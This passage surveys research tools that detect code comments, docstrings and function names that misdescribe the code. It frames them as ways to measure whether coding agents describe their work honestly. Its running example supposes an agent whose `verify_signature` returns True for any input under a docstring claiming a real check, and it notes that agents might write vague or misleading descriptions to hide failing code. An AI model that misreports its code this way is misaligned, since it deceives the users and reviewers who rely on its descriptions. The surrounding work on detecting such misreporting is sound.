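Xu, Wahab and colleagues therefore separate incorrectness from incompleteness. Documentation is incorrect if it over-promises, meaning that it describes behaviour the code doesn't have. For example, a function in the Python library pandas is documented as recording each successful use of another library, but it only sets a test mode and empties the list of results. Documentation is also incorrect if it directly conflicts with the code. A function in the project Hoppscotch is documented as returning the highest index plus one, but it returns the index itself. Documentation under-promises if it omits something the code does, such as moving to the start of a list before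 reading from it. It is then at most incomplete, and a programmer who calls the function may not need to know about the omitted behaviour.

The docstring of `verify_signature` is incorrect in both ways: it over-promises on the cryptographic check and directly conflicts with the code on invalid signatures.

DocPrism, the tool that Xu, Wahab and colleagues built, gives the model a form to fill in, because telling it not to report omissions didn't work. The model first summarizes the documentation and the code. It then answers a yes-or-no question about each kind of inconsistency, and after each yes it quotes the conflicting passages and explains the problem. An ordinary program then deletes everything the model entered under omissions. Because the form has a place for omissions, the model doesn't have to keep a set of definitions in mind or leave out any findings.

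The researchers compared DocPrism with ordinary prompts on 52 Python functions that two of them had labelled by hand. The flag rate fell from as much as 98% with ordinary prompts to 14% with DocPrism, and F1 rose from at best 0.22 to 0.77. The improvement is large, but the test is tiny. The published scores imply that only six of the 52 functions had a real mismatch, and that DocPrism found five of them and raised two false alarms. (The published recall of 0.71 doesn't fit the other figures and is probably a misprint for 0.83.)

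DocPrism's filter is a problem for measuring honesty because it removes deliberate omissions along with harmless ones. For example, the shortened docstring "Return True if the signature is valid" is true but misleading. A model could reasonably list the missing warning about forged signatures as an omission, and the filter would then delete that entry.

### The human baseline

On the full set of 1,991 functions, DocPrism flagged 337, or 17%. The researchers examined every flag and confirmed 211, a precision of 0.63. About 11% of the functions therefore had confirmed incorrect documentation, and the true share is probably higher because nobody checked the 1,654 functions that DocPrism passed. The functions came from some of the most popular projects on GitHub, all under active development. In 47% of the confirmed inconsistencies, the code behaved differently from its description, and in another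 30% a feature was missing. Most of the rest were mismatched inputs, types or names.

Any claim that agents misdescribe code unusually often needs to be compared with this figure. If 11% of an agent's docstrings were false, that alone wouldn't distinguish it from the developers of well-known software. But much of the code in these projects is probably years old, and its comments have had time to go out of date. The functions in a new pull request haven't been through later edits, so the same rate there would be a worse sign. DocPrism can't distinguish documentation that was false from the start from documentation that became false later. The baseline may also not be purely human, since AI models may have written some functions in projects that are still active.

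A fair comparison also requires the same detector on both sides. On the same functions, Llama 3.1 flagged 17% with DocPrism's form and more than 90% with an ordinary prompt. Changing the model had a smaller effect. DocPrism flagged 14–19% of the functions in each language with Llama 3.1 and 17–24% with GPT-4.1.

DocPrism's mistakes could distort such a comparison too. Of its 256 false reports, 48% came from faulty reasoning, which newer models may well reduce. Another 35% arose because the model was given only one function at a time. For example, one function in the Python library Requests prints bug information that it gets by calling `info()`. DocPrism flagged it because the function's own code doesn't show that `info()` supplies bug information. An agent that divides its work among many small functions would probably get more of these false reports than one that writes a single long function,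 even if both described their code equally well.

The researchers needed 5 to 15 minutes to check each flagged function by hand, often because they had to read other functions that it called. At that rate, checking 337 flags would take between 28 and 84 hours. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 flagged functions independently. Their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some cases are hard even for people who can read the whole project.

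### One claim at a time

Claim-level checking splits a description, such as a docstring, into separate claims and checks each one against the source code. A single verdict on the whole docstring would be the same whether one of its ten sentences was false or all ten were. An investigator needs to know which claim is false to compare it with what the agent had seen and judge whether the agent was honest.

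Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, apply this to the long descriptions of code that language models write. Their method first builds a map of the project that records which functions, classes and variables depend on which others. It then retrieves the ones that the described function uses directly, which would often include the `info()` that DocPrism couldn't see. After that it splits the description into sentences, and a language model checks each sentence on four points:

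- whether it gives the right names for parts of the code (not whether those names are well chosen)
- whether it gives the right types, such as text or number
- whether it describes the behaviour correctly
- whether its content is relevant to the code

The points come from a study of 300 descriptions written by three language models. Of the errors that human readers found, 35% concerned behaviour, 33% were statements that were irrelevant or had no basis in the code, 15% concerned types, and 14% concerned names.

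Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the overall score is the share of checks passed:

score = checks passed / (4 × number of sentences)

The docstring of `verify_signature` has two sentences. Suppose the model marks both as failing on behaviour but passing on everything else. The docstring then passes six of eight checks and scores 0.75, although both sentences are false. This average may be reasonable for rating documentation quality, but a measure of honesty should count the false claims.

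On individual checks, the method was right about 93% of the time, though that figure may overstate how well it works if most sentences pass most checks. Its overall scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.46 for Python and 0.48 for Java, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without information about the rest of the project, these correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.44. The best competing method reached 0.40 and 0.41. For the test, Bae, Na and colleagues had ChatGPT write descriptions with at least one deliberate error each, because ordinary descriptions contained too few. Planted errors may be easier to find than those an agent makes while trying to get a difficult program to work.

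Sentences often contain more than one claim, as the second sentence of the docstring does. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes MemDocAgent, an agent that writes documentation for entire projects and checks it claim by claim. A language model breaks each draft into its smallest claims. A second model then checks whether any claims contradict the documents that the agent has already written about related parts of the project. If there are too many contradictions, the agent has to look up more information or rewrite the draft.

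A language model judged that, on average, 13% of the pairs of documents about directly connected parts of a project contradicted each other when written by documentation systems other than MemDocAgent. MemDocAgent reduced the rate by about three quarters. When two descriptions of the same function contradict each other, at least one is false, and a checker can detect this without understanding the code. But comparing documents would not catch a false claim that all of them repeated, such as that `verify_signature` performs a cryptographic check.

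Bae, Lee and colleagues therefore evaluate truthfulness separately, by checking the text against the source code. They multiply the share of claims that the code supports by the share of the text that is relevant to it. If the code supports 90% of the claims and 80% of the text is relevant, the score is 0.72. An entirely accurate document with 28% irrelevant text gets the same score, so only the share of supported claims is useful for measuring honesty.

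## Can running the code show that a comment is false?

A tool can check a comment by turning it into a test and running the code to see whether it behaves as described. Detectors that only read the comment and the code have to work out what the code would do. In their slides on iComment, a 2007 tool that checked comments about locks, Tan and colleagues wrote that comments, unlike code, can't be tested. Five years later, Tan was part of a team that did test comments.

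### Statements about missing values

In the programming language Java, a variable that should hold an object can instead hold `null`, meaning there is no object. A function that receives null may throw an exception, stopping and signalling an error. Java's documentation comments have a labelled line for each input and each exception, so software can easily find statements about null. Tan, Marinov and colleagues built a tool that turns these statements into tests (*@tComment*, 2012).

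The tool checks the words around "null". If a negation such as "not" or "never" appears within three words, it predicts that the function will throw an exception when that input is null. If there is no negation, as in "may be null", it predicts that the function will run normally. If the comment names a particular exception, it predicts that one. These rules interpreted 97–100% of the sampled lines correctly, depending on the project. A random test generator then calls the functions in many sequences, often passing null, and compares the results with the tool's predictions.

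In the date library Joda-Time, the comment on the function `setPeriod` described one input as "the chronology to use, not null". When a test passed null, the function raised no exception. The developers resolved the mismatch by changing the comment. Ordinary random testing looks for crashes, so it would have missed this mismatch.

Across seven projects, the tool reported 68 possible mismatches, of which 29 were real, a precision of 0.43. Some false alarms came from misread comments, such as when the tool took "if non-null, used to permit documents to be collected" to mean that null was forbidden. Tan and colleagues reported 16 mismatches to developers, who had fixed five by the time of publication, four by changing the comment and one by changing the code. Slides from the same research project, also titled *@tComment* (2012), put the number of fixes at 12.

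The tool interprets "not null" in a comment to mean that the function will reject null. The phrase could instead mean that callers shouldn't pass null, without specifying what happens if they do. In that case, the comment isn't false when the function accepts null.

### Tests written by a language model

Language models can write tests for comments on almost any subject. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) used them to test comments that language models had also written. They removed long human-written comments from 180 Java functions and asked three models to write new ones. One researcher compared each of the 540 new comments with the original comment, the code and the functions it called. A comment counted as inaccurate if any statement in it was demonstrably wrong about what the code did or was meant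 to do.

At least half of the comments by StarCoder, an open model, were inaccurate, as were a third of GPT-3's and about a fifth of GPT-4's. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. The study also gives no error rate for people, because the human comments were part of the standard for judging accuracy.

Kang and colleagues then tried nine existing methods on the 141 GPT-3 comments that they could label with confidence. The methods included neural networks trained to find contradictions, measures of textual similarity, and asking GPT-3. None of the methods' results had a statistically significant relation to the comments' accuracy. A weak relation could go undetected in a sample of 141, but a reliable method would probably have shown a significant one.

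Some of GPT-3's errors concerned the developer's intentions or referred to functions that didn't exist. More often, it misdescribed what the code did, sometimes even when the relevant code was visible. For example, one comment said that a function threw an exception if a certain input wasn't positive, but the function returned the special value "not a number". A test can expose this kind of error, in this case by supplying an input that isn't positive.

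In what the researchers call document testing, a language model writes tests from a comment and the function's name and inputs. It isn't shown the function's body, because it might then write tests that fit the code rather than the comment. The model first rewrites the comment as a list of properties in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]". It then writes three tests for each property, using existing tests as examples of how to set up the necessary objects. A program adds the new tests to the project and runs them, ignoring any that don't compile.

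According to one GPT-3 comment, a lookup returned null if it didn't recognize a column. The resulting test looked up a column called "UnknownCol", and the function threw an exception instead. The failed test identified the false claim and provided a counterexample.

But the test itself can be wrong. When a comment said that a function was "no longer supported", the model invented the property that calling it would have no effect. The function still worked, so the test failed although the comment was true. Another set of tests failed because they needed a data file that didn't exist.

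Document testing doesn't try to identify the bad tests. It assumes only that accurate comments lead to passing tests more often than inaccurate ones do. If a test passes with probability p₁ for an accurate comment and p₂ for an inaccurate one, then by Bayes' rule:

odds that the comment is accurate = prior odds × (p₁ / p₂)^passes × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂))^failures

Suppose two thirds of comments are accurate (prior odds of 2 to 1), p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6. Five passes and one failure raise the probability that the comment is accurate from 67% to 81%, while three passes and three failures lower it to 37%. The formula treats the tests as independent, but three tests based on the same misreading will probably fail together.

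The method worked best when one failed test outweighed ten passed tests. A comment with a single false sentence counts as inaccurate, even though most of its tests may pass.

Test results correlated significantly with comment accuracy (p < 10⁻⁹), but too weakly to judge individual comments by. Given one accurate comment and one that misdescribed behaviour, the score ranked the accurate one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One cutoff removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and 28% of the accurate ones. If a third of comments were inaccurate, more than half of those removed would be accurate.

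### Two tests for the signature check

The simplest way to test the docstring of `verify_signature` is to try one genuine signature and one forged one. These two tests are more thorough because they try many forgeries:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def test_accepts_genuine_signature():
    assert verify_signature(MESSAGE, SIGNATURE, PUBLIC_KEY) == True

@given(st.integers(0, 511))
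def test_rejects_altered_signature(position):
    forged = flip_bit(SIGNATURE, position)
    assert verify_signature(MESSAGE, forged, PUBLIC_KEY) == False
```

The three names in capitals stand for a matching message, signature and key that somebody made on another computer, so the tests don't need a cryptography library. The helper `flip_bit` changes one of the signature's 512 bits. The `@given` line makes Hypothesis, a Python testing tool, run the second test many times with different bit positions. The forgeries are as long as the real signature, so a function that only checked the length would fail.

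| Genuine signature | Altered signatures | What this proves |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | All rejected | Both claims hold for the inputs tried |
| Accepted | At least one accepted | The claim about invalid signatures is false |
| Rejected | All rejected | The claim about valid signatures is false, if the stored signature really matches |
| Rejected | At least one accepted | Both claims are false, on the same condition |
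| Error | Error | Nothing, until somebody finds the cause |

A function whose body is `return True` gives the second result. A function that compared every signature with a stored copy of the genuine one would pass both tests, but it would fail tests with more keys and messages.

An error is ambiguous because the function may be broken or the computer may just lack a library that it needs.

### Checking the test before blaming the code

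*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) deals with bad tests by running each one on a second version of the code. One of its examples is `startsWithAny`, a function from a widely used Java library that checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. The documentation said that the function ignored capitalization, but the code didn't. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini directly whether the two were inconsistent, its answer was usually no. The code that compared the letters was several function calls away, where the model couldn't see it.

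CASCADE first has a language model list the testable claims in the documentation and write tests for them. One test might check that "HELLO World!" counts as starting with "hell". If all the tests pass on the existing code, CASCADE reports nothing. If any fail, the model writes a new version of the function from the documentation, without access to the original body, and CASCADE runs the same tests on it.

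The new version would ignore capitalization, as documented, so the "hell" test would fail on the old code and pass on the new. CASCADE counts this as evidence of a mismatch. If the model had instead written a test that, contrary to the documentation, required the text to start with every string in the list, the test would probably fail on both versions, and CASCADE would ignore it. If a test passes on the old code but fails on the new, the new code is probably faulty, so CASCADE drops the whole function.

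To evaluate the tool, Kiecker and colleagues examined 4,474 past changes to Java projects and found 71 runnable functions where developers had later corrected the documentation. They tested each function with its old and its corrected documentation. Using only the first set of test results, the tool had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.59. When it also used the second version of the code, precision rose to 0.88 and recall fell to 0.21. With both, it caught 15 of the 71 mismatches and raised two false alarms. In both false alarms, the documentation left a detail unspecified, and the second version of the code and the tests made the same wrong assumption about it.

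CASCADE accepted the corrected documentation for 87% of the mismatches it caught, which suggests that it had found the actual errors. C4RLLaMA, the fine-tuned model that reads code without running it, did so for fewer than half of the mismatches it caught. When nine in ten functions matched their documentation, CASCADE's precision fell to 0.39, but no competing method got above 0.20.

The researchers also ran earlier versions of the tool, mostly with a weaker model, on current software. In the nine projects for which they list findings, the tool checked 7,756 functions and flagged 74, of which 30 had real mismatches. The researchers considered 17 of these too minor to report. Maintainers fixed 10 of the other 13, and the remaining three were mainly in projects with little active maintenance. One project's maintainers rejected a report about a hash function, which turns an object into a number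 for quick lookup. The function differed slightly from its documentation but still met Java's general rules for hash functions, and the researchers reclassified the case as minor.

Some of the mismatches came from bugs in the code. In the C# library Bogus, a function was supposed to return a random number between two limits, but it crashed when the lower limit was very high. The documentation correctly described what the function should have done. Another report concerned the Rust function `set_value`, which returned the difference between the old and new values. The tests expected it to return the new value, but the documentation had never said so, which made it incomplete rather than false.

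CASCADE could also miss the false docstring of `verify_signature` if the cryptography library still won't install. The new version of the function would try to use the library and fail both tests. CASCADE would ignore the forgery test because both versions would fail it. It would drop the function altogether because `return True` would pass the test with the genuine signature and the new code would fail it. An investigator would need a computer on which the library works.

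### Rebuilding the code from its docstring

Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, define a docstring as equivalent to a function if a given language model can use the docstring and the rest of the file to write code that does the same thing as the function. The result depends on the model and on how much it can infer from the rest of the file.

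Their tool, Documentary, writes docstrings that meet this standard. A model writes a new body from the existing docstring, then compares it with the original body. If the two behave differently, the model describes the differences and revises the docstring. By default, Documentary does this up to five times, then makes a last attempt to remove anything the code doesn't support.

The researchers tested Documentary on 238 Python functions, using each project's own tests to check whether the rebuilt code behaved the same. It succeeded for 127 functions (53.4%), compared with 81 (34.0%) when the model wrote a docstring in a single step. The tests covered at least half of each function, so differences in the untested parts could have gone unnoticed. When Documentary judged a docstring equivalent, the test results agreed in 66.4% of cases according to one part of the paper and 88.9% in another.

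A model that saw Documentary's docstrings but not the code correctly predicted 74.2% of the results that tests expected, compared with 70.2% using the single-step docstrings and 58.3% using the originals. In a separate measure of usefulness, 11 people rated Documentary's docstrings 3.76 out of 5 for helping them understand the code and the originals 2.58, but they weren't significantly faster with either.

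Equivalence is useful for measuring honesty because it can catch half-truths. A model that rebuilt `verify_signature` from the shortened docstring "Return True if the signature is valid" would almost certainly write a real check, which would reject forgeries. The difference between the rebuilt function and the original shows what the docstring led a reader to expect. The model might well write the same check from the name `verify_signature` alone, so the test can't always show whether the docstring or the name misled the reader.

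Many harmless docstrings also fail the test. One function in the evaluation had only the docstring "Soft breaks", which is accurate but far too short to rebuild the code from. An agent shouldn't count as dishonest just because its docstrings are brief.

A docstring can also pass the test and contain a false statement. Eghbali and colleagues present equivalence as a guarantee that the documentation doesn't contradict the code, but one of Documentary's own examples seems to be a counterexample. It describes a function that reads a list of the websites allowed to send requests to a server. According to the docstring, if there is no list, the function uses an empty one, "allowing all origins." The function does use an empty list, but an empty list normally doesn't let every website in. A model can rebuild the right code from this docstring because the false part only explains the effect of the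 empty list.

### Finding an input that breaks the claim

Any forgery exposes `return True`, but a function that accepted forgeries only when the message was empty would pass the two tests above.

The second of those tests is a property-based test, which states a rule and lets software generate many inputs to check it. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents write such tests from documentation. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, designed so that arbitrary inputs would rarely trigger them. The documentation was correct, but the agent still had to find an input for which it disagreed with the code, as it would to expose a false docstring. Nine models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs.

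In *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), two agents that used Claude Opus 5 later scored 85% and 88% on the same bugs. Ordinary projects would probably be harder, because the benchmark leaves out behaviour that depends on files, networks or clocks.

When Jing and colleagues asked for ordinary tests, 59% of the failures they examined came from tests that expected the wrong result. When they asked for property-based tests, the agents more often missed the right input. In 31% of those failures, the agent had told the software to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% it had generated values from the wrong range.

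False alarms are also common outside benchmarks. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent that tests whether code has the properties claimed for it. Jing and colleagues cite a manual review that found 56% of the agent's bug reports on 100 popular Python packages to be valid.

What the agent reads before it writes the tests also matters. Shukla and colleagues compared two agents on 25 applications that coding agents had built from product descriptions. One wrote down rules from the product description before it opened the code, and the other saw only the code. Together they found 169 different bugs, but only 70 turned up in both searches. In a chat application, two parts of the code disagreed about who could remove a member. Both agents noticed, but the one without the product description proposed changing the part that was correct.

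These tests check whether the software does what the user asked for. A measure of honesty must instead test the code against the names and comments that the agent wrote. If `verify_signature` accepted every signature and its docstring said so, the function would fail a test based on the user's request but pass one based on the docstring, because the agent described its faulty code truthfully.

*METAMON* (2025) works in the opposite direction. It first generates tests that record what the code currently does, then prompts a language model several times to judge whether this behaviour fits the documentation. For `verify_signature`, such a test might record that the function returned True for the signature "abc". The model could detect this mismatch without reading the function's body. But the tests may not include the inputs that would reveal a mismatch.

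### Claims that tests cannot settle

Besides returning a result, many functions save files, send messages or change data that other parts of the program use. To test a claim that a function sends a receipt by email, a tester has to replace the mail server with a stand-in and check what reached it. Negative claims are even harder to test. Checking a docstring's claim that a function never writes to disk requires monitoring everything the function does, which is possible only for the inputs tried.

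Checking a claim about speed requires measurements, which vary with the computer and whatever else it is running. Checking the warning "very slow for messages over 10 MB" also requires agreement on what "slow" means. A test can show that one function took twice as long as another on a particular machine, but a small difference proves little.

Tests can't check the reason a comment gives, such as "skips the cache because keys change every hour". They also can't recover what the developer intended. GPT-3 described one function as accepting every compression method on a list, while the human comment said that only four were supported. Kang and colleagues point out that neither the function nor the code around it showed this limit.

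Vague descriptions are hard to test because the tester has to decide what they mean. If a comment says that a function "handles errors gracefully", one tester may expect the function to return an empty result and another may expect a clear error message. A failed test then shows only that the code doesn't match one interpretation. An agent that writes vaguely enough could avoid failing any test, although readers would learn very little from its comments.

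Much code can't run alone. It may need a database, a password, a particular device or an old version of a library. Kiecker and colleagues found 107 functions with incorrect documentation but could get only 71 of them to run. Eghbali and colleagues found usable functions in only 12 of 252 Python projects, partly because they also required existing tests that covered enough of the code. CASCADE reports no mismatch if its tests still don't compile after three repair attempts. A measure of honesty should count functions it can't test as unchecked, because otherwise an agent whose code is hard to run would look more truthful than it is.

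## How can software find function names that misdescribe the function?

Software can split a docstring's sentences into claims or turn them into tests. A function's name is usually only a few words long and its meaning depends on convention, so software has to compare what the code does with what programmers expect from a function with that name.

Several names can suit the same function. `check_signature`, `validate_signature` and `is_signature_valid` would all suit a function that really checked signatures, so a name can be true even if a tool would have chosen a different one. Høst and Østvold (2009), in *Debugging Method Names*, describe a sliding scale from highly appropriate to utterly inappropriate names. They add that subtle mistakes may be worse than gross ones, because a reader who doesn't notice the mistake can misunderstand the code for a long time.

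Most research on the problem concerns Java, whose programmers call functions methods.

### Rules for common words

Some misleading names follow patterns that software can look for. In *Linguistic antipatterns*, Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2015) described 17 kinds of recurring contradiction between the names, documentation and behaviour of code in open-source projects. For example, a function whose name starts with `get` might also change stored data, or one whose name starts with `is` might return something other than True or False. The programming tool Eclipse contains a function called `getMethodBodies` that returns nothing, and its list of inputs doesn't make clear where the result ends up.

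A static analyser can check many of these cases with a simple rule, as *IDEAL* and several earlier tools do. In Java, the first line of a function declares its return type, which the analyser can compare with the first word of the name. In Python, it usually has to look at the `return` statements instead. To find a getter that changes data, it has to look for instructions that write to data outside the function.

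These rules pass `verify_signature` because `return True` has the right form. They are also poor at catching functions that do the opposite of what their names suggest. To detect that a function called `enable_logging` turns logging off, the analyser needs to recognize the code that turns logging off in that project.

Not all programmers object to these patterns. Among 30 developers from outside the projects, 69% considered them poor practice, compared with 51% among 14 who worked on the code. People who know a project may have learned to read its odd names correctly.

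### Learning the conventions from existing code

Instead of writing the rules by hand, Høst and Østvold derived them from about 1.1 million functions in 100 Java applications. Their method has five steps:

1. Split each name into words and label the words as verbs, nouns, adjectives and so on. This groups names into patterns, such as "contains" followed by anything.
2. Describe each function by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it returns a truth value, contains a loop, writes to stored data or throws an exception.
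3. For each common pattern, calculate the share of functions that have each attribute. A pattern is common if it occurs in at least half of the applications and covers at least 100 functions.
4. Make a rule wherever that share is extreme compared with the shares for other patterns. If it is among the lowest 2.5%, for example, the rule states that a function with such a name shouldn't have the attribute.
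5. Flag every function that breaks a rule for its pattern.

The software flagged `containsField`, a function in the programming tool AspectJ. The function searches a list for a field (a named piece of data) and returns the field, or null if it finds none. But "contains" suggests a yes-or-no answer, and the function broke three rules for names with that verb. The software proposed names beginning with "find" instead. It also flagged `isCaching`, which changes a setting though its name suggests that it only checks one, and `setBinaryStream`, which creates and returns an object.

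A fourth case was a bug in the code. A function called `equals` could return true when comparing A to B but false when comparing B to A. The software suggested no better name, and Høst and Østvold thought this was right, because renaming a broken function doesn't fix it.

Høst and Østvold base the approach on Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a word's meaning is its use in the language. If most Java programmers use "contains" for functions that return a truth value, then that is what it means in Java. Høst and Østvold call this a crude democratic vote, and it can count careful programmers as wrong when they depart from common usage. In the testing library JUnit, 3.5% of the functions that the rules covered broke at least one, compared with 1–2% in most applications, although JUnit's programmers are known to care about names. Høst and Østvold suspect that JUnit's programmers were trying to improve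 on common practice. They also acknowledge that their figures really measure how typical a function is for its name.

The researchers examined 50 random flags and disagreed with 30% of them, mostly flags on slightly complicated getters and on functions that also wrote to a log. That is a precision of about 0.7, which is good for this kind of tool, but the sample was small and nobody counted the misleading names that the rules missed.

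A Java version of `verify_signature` might well be among those. None of the attributes records whether the result depends on the inputs. The function would break a rule only if nearly all functions named "verify" did something that it doesn't, such as calling another function. Høst and Østvold worried more about unexpected behaviour than missing behaviour, since a function might have a good reason to do nothing, whatever its name. For an honesty measure, missing behaviour matters more, because an agent might want to hide that a function doesn't do its job.

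### Comparing functions with similar bodies

In *Learning to Spot and Refactor Inconsistent Method Names* (2019), Liu, Kim and colleagues assumed that functions that do similar things should have similar names. They trained neural networks on 2.1 million functions from 430 Java projects to turn each name and each body into a list of numbers, so that similar names get similar lists and so do similar bodies. To check a function, their tool finds the other function with the most similar name and the one with the most similar body. If the names of those two begin with different words, it flags the function being checked. The tool compares only first words because the first word usually gives the action, while the rest varies from project to project.

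If a function's body is just `return true`, its nearest neighbours are probably other functions that just return true, with names such as `isEditable`. If the function is named `verifySignature`, the tool would probably flag it because "verify" differs from "is". However, it would probably also flag the name `acceptAnySignature`, which describes the body truthfully.

To test the tool, Liu and colleagues searched the projects' histories for changes in which a developer had renamed a function without changing its body. They kept 2,805 cases, labelling the old name inconsistent in about half and the new name consistent in the rest. This resembles the shortcut Panthaplackel and colleagues took with comments and has a similar weakness, because developers rename functions for many reasons, not only because the old name was wrong.

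The tool had a precision of 56.8% and a recall of 84.5%, which gives an F1 of 67.9%. That F1 was about 15 percentage points higher than an earlier method's, but a program that flagged every name would reach 66.7% on a set where half the names are inconsistent.

A trial with working developers went much better. Liu and colleagues ran the tool with different settings on 211,642 functions, comparing them with other functions from the same collection of projects. It flagged 4,430 (2.1%). They picked 100 of these at random and sent the developers pull requests with new names. Developers merged 40, approved another 26 and renamed four functions in their own way. They rejected nine and didn't answer 18, and in three cases they liked the new name but kept the old one. The tool can therefore suggest names that developers prefer, but the old names were not necessarily false, because a developer may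 accept `findUser` in place of `getUser` just because it is a little clearer.

### Guessing the name from the code

A search can only return names already in use, so later tools generate a name for the function and compare it with the actual one. MNire, the first of these, uses a neural network to generate a name from the words in the function's body, the types of its inputs and result, and the name of its class (the group of functions and data it belongs to). On the test set of Liu and colleagues, MNire raised precision to 62.7% and recall to 93.6%, according to its project page, *Suggesting Natural Method Names to Check Name Consistencies*.

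Its successors mainly added context. Cognac also uses the functions that call the one being checked and the functions it calls. GTNM uses the function's documentation and other functions from the same file and related files. *A Context-based Automated Approach for Method Name Consistency Checking and Suggestion* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021) presents DeepName, which uses calling and called functions and other functions in the same class. This context helps with very short functions, such as one that only calls `calculateFlowLayout`. MNire suggested `getFlow` for it, while DeepName found the correct name, `getPreferredSize`, from words inside the called function.

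MNire and Cognac compare the generated name with the actual one by counting shared words. Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How are We Detecting Inconsistent Method Names?*, give the formulas. Precision is here the share of the generated words that occur in the actual name, and recall is the share of the actual name's words that occur in the generated one. Combining them as F1 gives

score = 2 × shared words / (words in the generated name + words in the actual name)

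The tool flags the name if the score is below a cutoff, which is 0.85 for Cognac. Suppose `verify_signature` calls a cryptography library, and the network generates `check_signature`. The names share one word, so the score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, and the tool flags an accurate name because the network generated a synonym. If the network generates `verify_signature` for the version that only runs `return True`, the score is 1 and the tool doesn't flag the inaccurate name.

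| Generated name | Actual name | Score | At a cutoff of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `check_signature` | `verify_signature` | 0.50 | Flagged |
| `verify_signature` | `verify_signature` | 1.00 | Passed |
| `create_form_data` | `delete_form_data` | 0.67 | Flagged |
| `do_bind_current_configuration` | `do_setup` | 0.33 | Flagged |

The last two rows use examples from *Automating Method Naming with Context-Aware Prompt-Tuning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The names for creating and deleting score higher than the synonyms in the first row, although they have opposite meanings. In the last row, `do_setup` was a good name for a function that applies a configuration, but it shares only "do" with the generated name.

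The cutoff is so high that two names rarely pass unless they contain the same words. If they have the same number of words and differ in one, they need at least seven words each to reach 0.85. If the only difference is an extra word in one name, the longer name needs at least four words. Few function names are that long. When Kim and colleagues raised the cutoff to 1, so that only identical sets of words would pass, Cognac's accuracy on their data fell only from 47.1% to 46.6%.

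Zhu and colleagues train a model to judge directly whether a name fits a function, instead of counting words. They also generate related but wrong names for it to learn from. Their model was right about 80.8% of the names in Liu and colleagues' test set, compared with 76.6% for Cognac and 75.8% for DeepName, which also judges names directly. But all these results come from the same 2,805 examples, half of them labelled inconsistent.

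### Results on reviewed names

To find examples in which someone had explained what was wrong with a name, Kim and colleagues searched code reviews in 66 popular Java projects. They found 400 functions that developers had renamed after a reviewer's comment. One function, `register`, created and returned a new security token, so a reviewer proposed `generateToken`. The old name had fitted an earlier version of the code. Another function, `size`, returned only an estimate and was renamed `approximateNumEntries`.

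The accuracy of the tool by Liu and colleagues fell from 60.9% on the earlier dataset to 51.0% on the set of 400 old names and 400 new ones. Cognac's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing. Both tools flagged most of the old names, but also most of the new names, which reviewers had approved. Reviewers tend to prefer descriptive names. Names in this set average 4.5 words, compared with 2.5 in the earlier dataset, and a network is less likely to reproduce a longer name exactly.

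Kim and colleagues also point out that bad guesses make these tools look good at catching inconsistent names. If a network generated nonsense, its output would never match the actual name, so the tool would flag everything and catch every inconsistent name. They recalculated the results, counting a catch only if the network had generated the exact name that the developers chose after review. Cognac's recall fell from 80% to about 6%, and GTNM's from 66% to 16%. This standard is too strict for a detector, which can correctly flag `register` as misleading without generating `generateToken`. But the results do show that when these tools caught an inconsistent name, they usually hadn't generated the right one.

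### Results on ordinary code

Most names in real projects are fine, so Kim and colleagues mixed the 400 old names with 13,137 other names from the same files, which they assumed to be good. About 3% of the names in the mixture were inconsistent, so a program that flagged names at random would have a precision of about 3%. Cognac's precision was 2.7% and GTNM's was 2.2%. The paper gives 4.9% for the tool by Liu and colleagues, but the published recall and false-alarm rate imply about 3.0%.

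Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names*, ran a much larger test on the 430 projects that Liu and colleagues had used. They began with 4,597 renamings in which the body of the function hadn't changed. After they removed corrected typos and similar trivial cases, three developers judged a sample of 351 and found only 237 of the old names inconsistent with the code. The other renamings swapped synonyms ("new" for "create"), shortened a word or changed the word order. Two of the researchers then checked the rest by hand, which left 2,443 inconsistent names and 1,296,743 presumed good ones, a ratio of 1 to 531.

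They tested five tools, including CAN, a network from 2016 that its developers had designed only to suggest names:

| Tool | Inconsistent names caught | Good names flagged | Precision when half are inconsistent | Precision at 1 to 531 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 70% | 58% | 54.4% | 0.3% |
| CAN | 96% | 81% | 54.5% | 0.3% |
| MNire | 92% | 71% | 56.4% | 0.3% |
| Cognac | 93% | 82% | 53.3% | 0.5% |
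| GTNM | 84% | 66% | 55.1% | 0.4% |

The tools caught about the same share of inconsistent names in both tests. Precision, the share of flagged names that are actually inconsistent, fell sharply because the tools also flag most good names. On the full collection, the tool by Liu and colleagues would flag about 1,700 of the 2,443 inconsistent names and about 756,000 of the other names.

The true precision is probably higher than these figures. Wang and colleagues checked 383 of the presumed good names by hand and found that 17 of them, or 4.4%, were inconsistent. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 57,000 unrecorded inconsistent names, compared with the 2,443 known ones. If the tool by Liu and colleagues caught 70% of those as well, its precision would be about 5.5%, and around 17 of every 18 flags would still be wrong.

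Many of this tool's errors come from comparing the wrong functions. In 87% of the 198 errors that Wang and colleagues examined, the function with the most similar body had a name with a different first word. Usually that function did something else. For example, the tool matched a function that removed a lock with one that created a row of buttons, because their code had a similar structure. In 17% of these mismatches, the two functions did the same thing, but their programmers had chosen different verbs, such as "shutdown" and "close". Tools that generate names also had trouble with synonyms, including "get" and "retrieve". All five tools did better on short, simple functions, which are also the easiest for a person to check.

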